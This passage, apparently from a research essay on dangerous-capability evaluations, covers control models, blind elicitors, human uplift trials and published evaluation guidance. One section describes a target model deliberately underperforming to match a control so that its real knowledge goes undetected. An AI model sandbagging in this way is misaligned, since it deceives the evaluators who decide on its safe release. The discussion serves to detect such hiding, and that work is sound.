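| What goes wrong | Example | Correct estimate | The 36% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control has some of the knowledge | It knows 10% of the answers | 42% | too low |
| The control is worse at using cues | A well-matched control would score 46% | 30% | too high |
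| The target gets some answers wrong that it knows | It does so one time in ten | 43% | too low |
| The questions the target can't answer are unusually hard to guess | The control scores 35% on them | 42% | too low |
| The evaluator tuned the target's prompt on the test questions | It would score 58% on new ones | 29% | too high |

Recording the stages separately helps interpret the result. Suppose the target scored 55% and the control 33% with the answer options, but before any solved examples or fine-tuning. The estimate at that point was already 33%. The later stages raised the target's score by seven points but the estimate by only three, well within the error, so most of the later gain probably came from the procedure.

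A false-target run can test the estimate. The evaluator picks one wrong option for each question and rewrites the hints to favour it. Suppose the control now gives the chosen wrong answers 39% of the time, almost as often as the 41% at which it gave the right answers before. Its earlier score would then have come mainly from following hints. If the target knows 36% of the answers and behaves like the control on the rest, it should give the chosen wrong answers to about 39% of the remaining 64%, or 25% of all questions. A result far from 25% would mean that at least one assumption is wrong.

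### Any help an attacker could supply

A serious objection to separating the two sources in a danger assessment is that an attacker who wants to shut down a waterworks doesn't care whether the model remembered the manual or worked out the answer from a hint. If the attacker could supply the hint, the evaluator should too, and the 62% is the number that matters.

Official guidance tends to support this approach. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), on general-purpose AI, requires companies that sign it to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that how much attackers can get from a model varies with their technical skill, subject expertise and computing power. It also cites research finding that elicitation can improve performance as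 much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so an evaluation that leaves it out could badly underestimate the danger.

The opposing view is that the total doesn't show what the model adds. Suppose the control is an older model that anyone can download. An attacker with the same hints could already get 41%, so releasing the new model raises this by 21 points. A developer that tried to remove the manuals from the model also can't use the 62% total to check whether the removal worked, because the model might still contain them or might be good at using hints.

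I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. More precisely, they need different comparisons.

| Decision | What to measure | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish the parameters | Total score with any help an attacker could supply, including fine-tuning | The same attacker using the best model already available |
| Whether to offer the model through a website | Total score with the prompts and tools that users will have | The same users without the model |
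| Whether removing the manuals worked | Knowledge of held-out facts from the manuals | A model that never had them |
| Whether the model can act without human help | Score before any hints about the task | The score with hints |

Even for the first two decisions, the evaluation should include only help that an attacker really has. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't write a hint that contains it, but an evaluator with the answer key can. A blind elicitor is therefore useful on either view. How much the elicitor should know depends on the attacker. A former employee of the controller's manufacturer could supply a lot, so an elicitor standing in for that person should have the same expertise.

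### When the controls hide real knowledge

Strict controls make it easier to miss what a model knows. The elicitor can't follow up on a promising reply, the model gets no hints about the task, and the subtraction removes credit for any right answer the control could also have reached, even if the model knew it.

The problem is worse if the model underperforms deliberately. Suppose the target knows a third of the answers but aims for the score of a model that knows none. It gets 41%, like the control, so the estimate is zero. A clumsier attempt might be detectable. If the target scores 30% when a well-matched control scores 41%, the estimate is −19%, although the true share of known answers can't be negative. The difference between the scores is more than two standard errors, so the evaluator should suspect that the target is avoiding right answers or that something else is suppressing its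 score.

Fine-tuning on questions about other controllers is a good next step. If the target then rises to 62% and the control only to 43%, the estimate becomes 33%, and the training is unlikely to have supplied the difference. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining elicitation techniques tends to work better than using one alone, which is a reason not to stop after a single method fails. The evaluator can also try the whole procedure on a password-locked model to find out whether it detects a capability the model is known to have.

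In practice, evaluators can run the strict procedure first and then let a second team use any method it can think of, including expert hints. The first result is a cautious estimate of what the model knows, and the second is a better guide to what someone might do with the model. If only the second team succeeds, the evaluators can give its successful prompts to the control model to see whether the prompts supplied the answers.

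### People with and without a model

Another way to measure what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

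The trial had several of the controls described above. The researchers registered their plan in advance. The assessors did not know which group had produced each laboratory sample, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before assessment. The participants were novices, so they could not unknowingly feed the models expert answers.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis done afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

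These results measure what the models added for these people, which can be much less than what the models knew. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and if a video teaches a technique well, a model that knows the same technique adds little. The participants may also have been bad at drawing out what the models knew. 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

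Novices gained much more in a computer-based trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. On a long-answer virology test, however, novices with and without access did about equally well. The overall gain was probably larger than in the laboratory partly because a model can write the whole answer to a question on a screen, while a person still has to carry out its instructions at a bench.

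The computer trial also compared people who had models with models alone. The people with models sometimes did better, so the people were probably contributing something too. A trial with all three groups (people alone, the model alone, and both together) comes closer to separating the two sources than one that only compares people with and without a model.

### What guidelines and system cards include

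Published guidelines are more thorough about missed capabilities than about answers supplied by the elicitation procedure. The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing a capability or being deceived by the model. It also requires enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that could make scores too low, but has no matching requirement for help that makes them too high. Its appendix on evaluations does require "internal validity", which in science usually means that a result has the cause the researchers claim. A control model would be a good way to establish this, but the appendix doesn't mention control models, false targets or blind elicitors.

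The code does require companies to give evaluators suitable access to activations, information about relevant training data, and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Information about the training data could help evaluators find facts that a model can't have learned. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the code's elicitation requirement. The measures it lists, such as more computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, all give the model more help.

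METR's 2024 guidelines include more checks. Evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and test on another, look for signs that the model memorised solutions, and try the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4. They use the reference model to check that the procedure gives a reasonable score, so it can already have the knowledge in question. METR also allows evaluators to repair some failures during the final test, or count them as successes, if they have superficial causes such as a refusal or a bug. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it could let evaluators supply part of a result. METR described the recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in full.

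The International Network's 2026 guidance warns about both errors. It recommends using separate data for tuning and testing, recording every change to the procedure, and checking automatic graders against human judgement. Evaluators should not look at the final test items while tuning, which partly blinds them. The guidance suggests comparing results with human or AI baselines, but it doesn't call for a control model that lacks the knowledge, a false target, or an elicitor who doesn't know the answers.

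The system cards that developers publish about their models contain several kinds of comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its judgement about chemical and biological weapons partly on how little the model differed from Claude Mythos 5.1. This comparison can cancel out help that both models received, but it measures the new model's advantage over the other rather than its knowledge. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology trials that measured how much the model helps people, alongside expert testing and automated tests.

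Outside evaluators also depend on what developers give them. In its summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on one AI research task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic's staff already had a view of how capable the model was, so their answers are not blind evidence, though they may well have been right.

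*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance on automated tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026. NIST has since started a programme that tests models on "blind" data, meaning test data the models have not been exposed to in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This guards against memorised answers, but an elicitor who knows the answers could still reveal them to the model.
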